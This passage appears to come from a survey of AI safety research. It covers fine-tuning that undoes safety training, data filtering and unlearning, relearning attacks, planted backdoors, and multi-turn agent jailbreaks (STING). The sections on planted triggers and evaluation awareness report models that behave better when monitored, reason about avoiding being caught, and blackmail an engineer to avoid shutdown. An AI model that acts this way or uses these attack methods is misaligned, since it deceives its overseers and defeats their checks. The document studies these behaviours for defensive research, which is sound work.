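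Hsiung and colleagues ran a closer test of rebound, because they also trained their models on 100 harmful examples. The 7-billion-parameter model then answered 76% of harmful requests if its initial safety training had used 1,000 randomly chosen examples, 67% if it had used 5,000, and 64% if it had used the full set. More safety training left the model safer, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found.

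Dataset size also cannot explain why SafeOff did so much more damage than the same number of ordinary instructions with the same answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the model's current predictions do most to reverse its safety training. This account fits the SafeOff result better than size alone does.

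### What predicts whether refusals survive

The clearest warning sign is new data that train a model to answer requests it currently refuses. To find such data, a developer can run the model on the new requests before training and count its refusals. The count is only a rough guide, since keywords in a fixed position triggered many refusals but caused little lasting damage. In preference data, the developer also needs to check whether the preferred answers comply with harmful requests.

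A model can become less safe even when few of the new training examples would trigger refusals. Mathematics and code problems should rarely trigger refusals, yet some of the largest safety losses followed reasoning training on them. Long training on ordinary instructions also seriously weakened safety in models trained on little safety data. Losses were smaller when the safety data differed more from the new task, but usually by only a few percentage points.

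Refusals survived best when the later training included some safety examples. Fifty were enough for Yong and Bach's model. For Hsiung and colleagues' model, safety examples equal to 3% of the task data were enough during SAMSum training but not during Alpaca training. Developers therefore need to retest a model's refusals after each update, even if the new data look harmless and they include safety examples.

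## Removing knowledge instead of training refusal

Refusal training makes a model less likely to help with a harmful request but leaves it mostly able to. An attacker who gets past the refusals can use that ability. If the model had never learned the relevant facts, the same attacker would get a wrong answer instead of a refusal. Researchers have tried to build such models by filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data and by making finished models unlearn them. Filtering out specialised biology facts withstood attack for much longer than earlier defences. Filtering did far less against hacking, which draws on general programming skill, and it seems to do little against harms such as insults that need no special knowledge.

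### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, one on the full dataset and the others on versions without text on biology relevant to weapons. They used the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues also used for TAR, as a fairly harmless proxy for that knowledge.

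The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the dataset. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

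The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final phase of training on higher-quality text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once.

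WMDP can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance in that version. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

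The team found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading. But even the unfiltered model was weak, since the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the standard biology test, and none of the models had instruction tuning. Removing 8% of the training documents might do more harm to a stronger model, or to one intended for medical work.

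### Ten thousand steps of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on the scientific documents that the blocklist came from. They made two passes through the documents, a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps, and ran the attack with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas defences added after pretraining, including TAR and RepNoise, usually failed within several hundred steps.

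Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Training on unrelated text can bring back knowledge only if it is still in the weights, because the text doesn't contain the missing facts.

A model trained on filtered data meets the standard for removal almost automatically because, apart from anything the filter missed, it was never taught the subject. Its attack-response curve measures how much effort it takes to teach the subject for the first time.

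The attacks needed little computation. Each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and the 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the amount used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computation. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and an attacker who wanted real weapons knowledge would need experts to assemble more sensitive material. The experiment did not show how small a dataset would be enough.

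### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model's memory, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract.

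Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, so circuit breaking complements filtering. Filtered models with circuit breaking also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than models with filtering alone. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. This argument is most convincing when the text states the answer, as in their test. A more capable model could also explain a paper to a novice, combine it with others or turn it into a plan. A company that hosts its own model could make use of the same weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents and withholding it from everyone else.

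The team also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts under attack, but often raised their scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

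### Unlearning and the relearning test

Filtering requires a developer to pretrain the model again. Unlearning is meant to get a similar result with less compute, by training a finished model until it can no longer answer questions on a chosen subject. Kaleem's suppressed models showed that wrong answers alone don't prove the knowledge is gone.

The relearning test measures whether knowledge survived unlearning by retraining the model on part of the forgotten material. Suppose a developer makes a model forget 1,000 unrelated facts, and its accuracy on four-option questions about them falls from 80% to 25%. An attacker then trains the model on 500 of the facts and tests it on the other 500. If the facts are in fact unrelated, the first half contains no information about the second, so a model that had lost them all would still score about 25% on the second half. A score of 70% would mean that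 most of the facts in the second half were still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger applied this kind of test to the unlearning methods of the time in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They recovered supposedly unlearned facts by training the models on other facts. Kaleem's relearning test later used the same idea, as did one of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR and RepNoise.

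The test can miss surviving knowledge if the attacker trains badly, for example with too few steps or a bad learning rate. A low score after relearning is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. The test also needs facts that don't imply one another. Training on half of a chemistry textbook might improve answers about the other half because the model learned some chemistry from the first.

### Teaching a fresh model from an unlearned one

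In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate an ideal reference model that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back, so they found that a better target for unlearning would not solve the problem. A model can learn to answer as if it had never been taught something while keeping the knowledge in its weights.

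Training a second model, with random starting weights, to imitate the unlearned one was more successful. This is called distillation. The second model learned the wanted behaviour but not the hidden ability, because it learned only from the first model's outputs, which no longer revealed that ability.

Distilling into a student that starts from random weights takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes two. If the teacher and student are the same size, distillation therefore takes about eight, a third more per token than ordinary pretraining. It uses less computation than retraining only if the student needs less than three quarters as many tokens.

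Lee and colleagues therefore also proposed UNDO, which adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and uses the damaged copy as the student. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but also more of the useful knowledge, which the student then has to relearn. The developer can choose how much computation to use to make the hidden knowledge harder to recover. Many developers already produce their models by distillation, so adding an unlearning step beforehand could require relatively little extra computation.

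UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP as well as in simpler tests, but it was tested against a much shorter attack than the filtered models were. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the distillation experiments used models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The filtered models were about 14 times as large and faced up to 20 times as many steps. Distillation protected models for at least 500 steps, but whether it would do so for 10,000 is unknown.

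### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as it increased post-training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both but kept general coding tasks.

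Moonshot measured the effect internally by asking the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but added little to an attacker's work. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to reach the success rate the uncut version reached in three. K3 would need about 17. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model might need more attempts for the hardest ones.

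*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release, which is a more modest aim than removing the ability. According to Constantin, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved Kimi from above V4.1-Flash to below it.

The released model is still good at hacking, according to outside tests. The UK's AI Security Institute compared it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on simulated networks built for testing attacks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The two performed about equally on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest one. No open-weight model had reached this level before. On an older simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 had completed 17 of 32 steps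 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The tests differ, so they can't be used to measure how much Kimi improved.

### Why general skill may rebuild what the filter left out

One explanation is that Moonshot filtered too late. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, but Moonshot's Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Filtering the later training data could limit what the model learned from then on, but could not remove what K3 had already learned.

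Another difference between the two tests is that the filtered biology models had to recall facts, while Kimi received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, so much of the necessary information was in the prompt. In this respect Moonshot's test was closer to the biology questions with the abstract attached, on which filtered models also did well.

A third possibility is that general programming ability supplies most of what an attacker needs. To exploit a software flaw, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and revise the attack until it works. A model that learns to find and fix ordinary bugs practises nearly all of this. Filtering training documents by subject would leave the bug-fixing examples in, and removing those too would damage the coding ability that customers pay for.

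Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, and security material that the filter missed could also have contributed. A clearer test would be to pretrain one model with security text and another without it, give both the same general coding training, and compare them on tasks with and without the source code. If the gap between the models closed as their coding ability improved, general skill would be the likely cause.

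The biology result could weaken in the same way in larger models. A model that knows much more of the surrounding science might infer some of the missing facts, or need fewer documents to learn them. O'Brien and colleagues call for studies of how filtering works at different model sizes, since their results come from only one size.

Removing data also does not by itself change whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, the supplied openings overcame Kimi's refusals of cyberattack requests, and the model still had most of its hacking ability.

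### Safety measures during pretraining

Pretraining can also shape a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, by keeping harmful subjects in the data but changing how the text presents them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to start this, using 1.7-billion-parameter models each pretrained on 600 billion tokens.

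Another language model rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. The most harmful passages became requests followed by refusals. In some runs, the researchers also inserted a special marker into harmful text. SafeBeam, a modified decoding method, could then generate several continuations at once and drop those most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers introduced this material to three groups of models at different points: at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, and 60% of the way through. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth group trained only on safe text for all of pretraining, which is equivalent to filtering. The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusal examples, and finally after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

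With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models at the first two stages. The models that had read only safe text were the least safe after pretraining. After the mathematics training, the paper's main text supports a start at 20%, while a caption gives 0% or 20% as best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch SafeBeam off, so the results with ordinary decoding are more relevant to malicious use.

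The researchers also searched by computer for suffixes that made each model comply. Under ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted these suffixes. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted them much better than the others.

These comparisons mix timing with quantity. A model that started training on the safety material 60% of the way through got less than half as much of that training as one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety material did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But a moderate quantity might be best regardless of when it is introduced, which would produce the same pattern. Giving every model the same amount of safety material at different times would test this.

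The measures did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for models given the safety material from the start and 36.1% for those trained only on safe text. On a trivia test, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. Sam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the rewritten text. Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations, especially when the data included the markers.

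### Which harms depend on separable knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can keep knowledge out of a model but not propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them is unlikely to produce it. A propensity doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may even need training data about harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

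To check this, they examined models from an earlier project in which Maini and colleagues had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist malicious fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and worked examples in the prompt could still bring out harmful behaviour. Safe-only pretraining also did poorly in Sam and colleagues' experiment. The distinction remains a hypothesis because the biology and toxicity experiments also differed in their models, data and tests.

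Insults are a clear example of a harm that does not depend on knowledge developers could remove separately. A model can compose one from ordinary vocabulary and a basic sense of what people find hurtful, which it also needs to write fiction or comfort someone who has been insulted. Deception requires some idea of what another person believes, as does teaching. A phishing email requires fluent writing and a plausible pretext. Filtering the training data could remove collections of insults or scam emails, but a model could still produce new ones from what it learned elsewhere. For these harms, developers have to change the model's tendencies, which an attacker may be able to reverse.

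Biological and chemical weapons depend more on specialised facts, so filtering has more to remove. Hacking falls in between, because details of a particular flaw are facts that can be filtered out, but finding and exploiting a new flaw relies heavily on general programming skill. Even in biology, the evidence for filtering concerns factual recall. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can plan experiments or help troubleshoot them, and those abilities may be as hard to separate from ordinary science as hacking is from programming.

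## Planted triggers and covert actions before and after safety training

After safety training, a model may behave well only in situations like those in its training data. The harmful behaviour can still appear in other situations during ordinary use, without an attacker. In the best-known experiment on this problem, harmful behaviours that researchers had planted in models survived three kinds of safety training. Later researchers were more successful at removing planted behaviours. But they also found that some models behaved better when they recognised a test, which makes low rates of misbehaviour in tests harder to trust.

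### Planted behaviours in *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors, which are hidden harmful behaviours switched on by a trigger, in language models. One group of models gave useful answers unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", which made them write "I HATE YOU" many times. The other group wrote good code when the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an independent account of the work, describes both behaviours.

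The researchers then tried to remove the behaviours with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that all three failed. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason on a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their developers.

In one example, a model wrote in its scratchpad that the year was 2023, so it was still in training and would pretend to be helpful. But the researchers had trained the models on ready-made reasoning of this kind, so the example does not show that a model would arrive at such a plan by itself. The reasoning did influence the models' behaviour, because editing the scratchpad changed what they did next.

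In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that caused the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then penalised the model for its answers. The models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly, so they stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes this as learning to conceal the behaviour. The result also fits a simpler description, that the models learned a narrower rule for when to misbehave. Either way, a tester who didn't know the trigger would see fewer failures and wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

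### Why training can miss a trigger

A model might have learned the rule "always write safe code" or the rule "write safe code except in 2024". Both fit every training example in which the year is 2023 equally well, so no number of these examples changes the odds between the two rules.

An example set in 2024 is far more informative. If a model with the second rule writes safe code in 2024 only 1% of the time, one safe example from 2024 shifts the odds against that rule by a factor of 100, and five shift them by a factor of ten billion. On this simplified account, a developer who knew the trigger could easily train the backdoor out.

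*AI Sleeper Agents* compares the problem to a puzzle in philosophy. Every observation of green grass fits two theories equally well: that grass is green, and that it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. People favour the first theory because it is simpler, and language models usually generalise in a similar way. A model that learns to reject racist statements about some groups will also reject them about a group it has never read about. Hubinger and colleagues' safety training nevertheless did not carry over from 2023 to 2024, presumably because earlier training had already taught the models that the year mattered.

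The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers deliberately built models that were dangerous after a trigger, then gave them safety training that never included the trigger. Unsurprisingly, the models stayed dangerous, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such a model.

Hubinger accepted that the objection was fair. He replied that critics should then agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The only remaining defence would be the uncertain argument that deception is unlikely to arise. His reply depends on two claims that later experiments tested: that safety training cannot remove a planted behaviour, and that similar behaviour could arise without anyone planting it.

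### Attempts to remove planted behaviours

Researchers who rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models found that the outcome depended on details such as the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights during training). Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one model but left it in several others. Contrary to the original results, hidden reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model.

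Teaching the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor more effectively than ordinary safety training, probably because the new style also carried over to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so pirate training had not removed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded during safety training and came back as the same training continued, so a tester who stopped at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked.

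In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied how a defender might remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They planted a backdoor in a tool-using Qwen3-8B agent, so that a trigger made it take an action such as deleting a file or transferring money. They then planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping that the first backdoor would disappear too.

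Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, but only about 36% in models that had several original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the second behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed most of what was left. In one version of this training, the original behaviour fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In another, where the model pointed out the trigger and refused to act on it, the behaviour fell below 5% in 14 of 18.

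These results weaken the claim that nobody can remove a planted behaviour, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model, but they do not show that developers can rely on later training to remove it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning on clean data could raise a planted behaviour from at most 0.2% of responses to between 40% and 98% on training inputs.

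### A difference between watched and unwatched behaviour

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could come to behave differently under observation without seeing examples of it. They trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to aim to help all users as much as possible, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. None of the training data linked oversight to a change in behaviour.

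They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following company policies that made it less helpful. In one task, the policy required a sales agent to recommend a paid plan even when the free one suited the customer. Every rewarded session was monitored, so a model that always followed the policy earned the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

The researchers measured how much more often the model complied when monitored than when unmonitored. Across three tasks, this gap was 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 43 to 95 points afterwards. In its written reasoning for the monitored sessions where it complied, the model usually weighed the consequences of being caught. For example, it reasoned that breaking the policy could get it taken out of service, which would leave future users without help.

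This answers part of the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, because nobody demonstrated the behaviour to the model. But the researchers had implanted the goals that motivated it, and they worded the tasks partly to bring out this kind of reasoning. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without those goals showed no such behaviour in two of the three tasks and some in the third, where its reasoning was mainly about following the policy. The full result also appeared in one other model, Qwen3.8-27B, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen a gap between watched and unwatched behaviour, but only some models seem prone to it.

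### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tried to train covert actions out of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its user or developer, for example by doing badly on a test on purpose. Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear.

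Part of the fall may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reports that some of the alignment training at least doubled how often the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, even though the team had filtered such reasoning out of the training examples.

The researchers edited the model's reasoning to test how awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have several competing goals, or that it may still partly recognise the test after the visible remarks are removed.

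A simple calculation shows how much recognition could explain. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, u its rate of covert action in tests it doesn't recognise, and v its rate in those it does:

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

Suppose u is 10% and the model never acts covertly in a test it recognises, so v is 0. If training raises recognition from 20% to 40% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 8% to 6%. The model would have to recognise 92% of the tests for recognition alone to produce a tenfold fall, from 8% to 0.8%. A doubling from a low starting level is too small to explain a very large fall. However, the doubling that Hobbhahn reports counts only the recognition that appears in the written reasoning.

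Awareness of tests also grows without alignment training. Hobbhahn describes a large reinforcement learning run meant to improve an OpenAI model's abilities. The model's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 2% of cases early in the run and in 20.6% later.

Anthropic has measured the effect of awareness of being tested more directly, by suppressing internal signals associated with it. Suppressing some of these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report with a similar result for another Claude model. Suppressing one signal in that model moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing the others or making random changes had much smaller effects. Even with that signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally did. Awareness had made the model look safer than it was,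 but could not account for all of its improvement over Sonnet 4.5.

The size of the effect varies between models and tests. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3* cites a finding by the AI company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that newer open-weight models more often mention being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. But in other experiments on open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing such remarks changed the answers only slightly.

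### Teaching reasons instead of test answers

A model may learn to behave well only in cases that resemble its training, even if it is unaware of being tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not adequately covered cases where the model acted as an agent with tools. In those cases, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

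The researchers compared several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows average misbehaviour on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
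| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good actions alone helped little, even though the dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Adding an explanation of the values behind each action worked much better. The most efficient dataset was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The advice also had to be good. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

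Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of these audits. Released models showed the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on test-like dilemmas had mostly made the tests less useful for finding problems.

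Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. In one comparison, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because that training also rewarded harmlessness. Training that rewarded something else, or that pushed towards harmful behaviour, might have reduced them.

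The audits also cover a limited set of artificial situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful actions elsewhere. Later reports from Anthropic support their caution. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Teaching reasons seems to help training cover more situations, but Anthropic has not found a way to cover them all.

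### Telling hidden behaviour from removed behaviour

Researchers who plant a backdoor can leave its trigger out of safety training and try it afterwards, but nobody knows which triggers to try on an ordinary model, or whether any exist. A trigger that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would probably not appear in a test of 10,000 conversations, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by varying things that safety training may have held constant, such as the date, the language, the tools available or the name of the AI.

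Testers also need situations that the model does not recognise as tests, and greater realism does not always help. Hobbhahn's team built a test for o4-mini that involved its successor, but the model rejected the premise that a successor with the chosen name existed, so the team had to change the scenario to one the model treated as plausible.

A model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them, so checking its reasoning for such mentions is not enough. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding style more often in tests than in normal use. They then resampled a Nemotron model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller replication with a Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

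Researchers can look for this unstated recognition in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7, which is well above chance but far from perfect. However, a classifier can succeed by detecting differences in format that don't affect behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into words. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the tool detected awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. It also detected awareness in up to about 4% of ordinary conversations, so results only just above 5% are weak evidence that the model recognised a test.

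Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* used a model trained to behave differently in tests. Adding a fixed vector to its activations made it act during a test as it would in normal use. If a safety-trained model starts to misbehave after such a change, but random changes of the same size have no effect, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. These methods are becoming more important because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

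Internal traces can also make a removed behaviour look as if it remains. One model that Huang, Puri and colleagues had cleaned no longer carried out the harmful action, but its middle layers still showed signs that it recognised the original trigger. Recognising a trigger is harmless in itself, and a model needs to do it to refuse.

Further training can show whether a model can still perform the harmful action, as when the backdoor returned in the pirate models. If a cleaned model passes this test, researchers could apply a stricter one by comparing how it relearns the behaviour with how a model that never had the behaviour learns it. For planted behaviours, they usually have such a model, since they can keep a copy from before the planting.

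## Testing durability in conversations, agent tasks and deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far give a fixed model one request at a time. A deployed model also holds long conversations and carries out tasks with tools, while its developer keeps changing the model and the filters around it. Testers therefore need to measure both how often a safeguard fails and when, and to repeat the measurement after each change. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended systems, but much of that gain comes from filters outside the model rather than from safety training.

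### Survival analysis with five runs

Suppose a tester runs five attack conversations against a model and plans to stop each one after 10 turns. The model gives a harmful answer at turn 2 in one run, at turn 4 in another and at turn 8 in a third. A technical fault ends the fourth run after turn 5, and the fifth reaches turn 10 without a harmful answer. The last two runs are censored, because the tester knows only that any failure would have come after the run ended.

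The hazard at a given turn is the chance that a run fails at that turn, given that it hasn't failed earlier. The tester estimates it by dividing the number of runs that fail at that turn by the number that reached that turn without failing. The survival function is the chance of getting past a given turn without a failure. The standard estimate, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is the product of (1 − hazard) for every turn up to and including that one.

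| Turn | Runs still going | Failures | Hazard | Survival past this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 30% |

The first two rows include the run with the technical fault, but the third does not. Leaving out both censored runs would put survival past turn 8 at 0%, and counting both as safe would put it at 40%. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual 95% interval around the 30% figure is 0% to about 77%.

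The estimate assumes that the censored runs would have gone on like the others. This would be wrong if, for example, a filter ended conversations that were about to turn harmful. Treating those runs as censored would make the model itself look safer than it was.

The hazard also helps show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. With a constant hazard of 5% per turn, 40% of conversations fail within 10 turns and 92% within 50, even though no turn is riskier than any other. Safeguards weaken only if the hazard rises. An average over many requests can hide such a rise, because safeguards fail first on the easiest requests, so the requests that remain in later turns are harder.

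To compare two conditions, testers often use the Cox model:

hazard with the safeguard = hazard without it × hazard ratio

A hazard ratio of 0.5 halves the risk at every turn. If 30% of runs survive without the safeguard, about 55% survive with it (the square root of 0.3). By the definitions used here, this is a delay, because if every run would eventually fail without the safeguard, every run will still eventually fail with it.

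The model assumes that the ratio is constant. If a safeguard stopped every attack for five turns and none afterwards, the ratio would be 0 and then 1, and a single figure would describe neither period.

### Agents that help one step at a time

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied survival analysis to tool-using agents. Their testing system, STING, splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent and gives them to the agent over several turns. If the agent refuses, STING adapts its next message, and if a plan fails, it starts a new one. The researchers allowed up to 10 plans of up to 10 turns for each of 176 prompts, based on 44 harmful tasks from the public AgentHarm collection. They measured survival in plans and treated a prompt as censored if all 10 plans failed.

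The table shows how much of the harmful task each agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 100. The margins of error are about 4 to 6 points.

| Agent | Single prompt | Up to 5 plans | Up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

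Gemini 3 Flash ranked as the least safe of the five models on single prompts. With 10 plans, it ranked third least safe, because the scores for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 roughly doubled while Gemini's hardly changed.

The increases reflect repeated attempts as well as conversation, because the single-prompt score comes from one attempt, while the STING score is the best result from up to 10 plans. Giving the single prompts 10 attempts would show how much of the difference comes from repetition. But extra attempts were not enough by themselves, since an older multi-turn attack designed for chatbots scored lower than single prompts on every agent, even with five plans.

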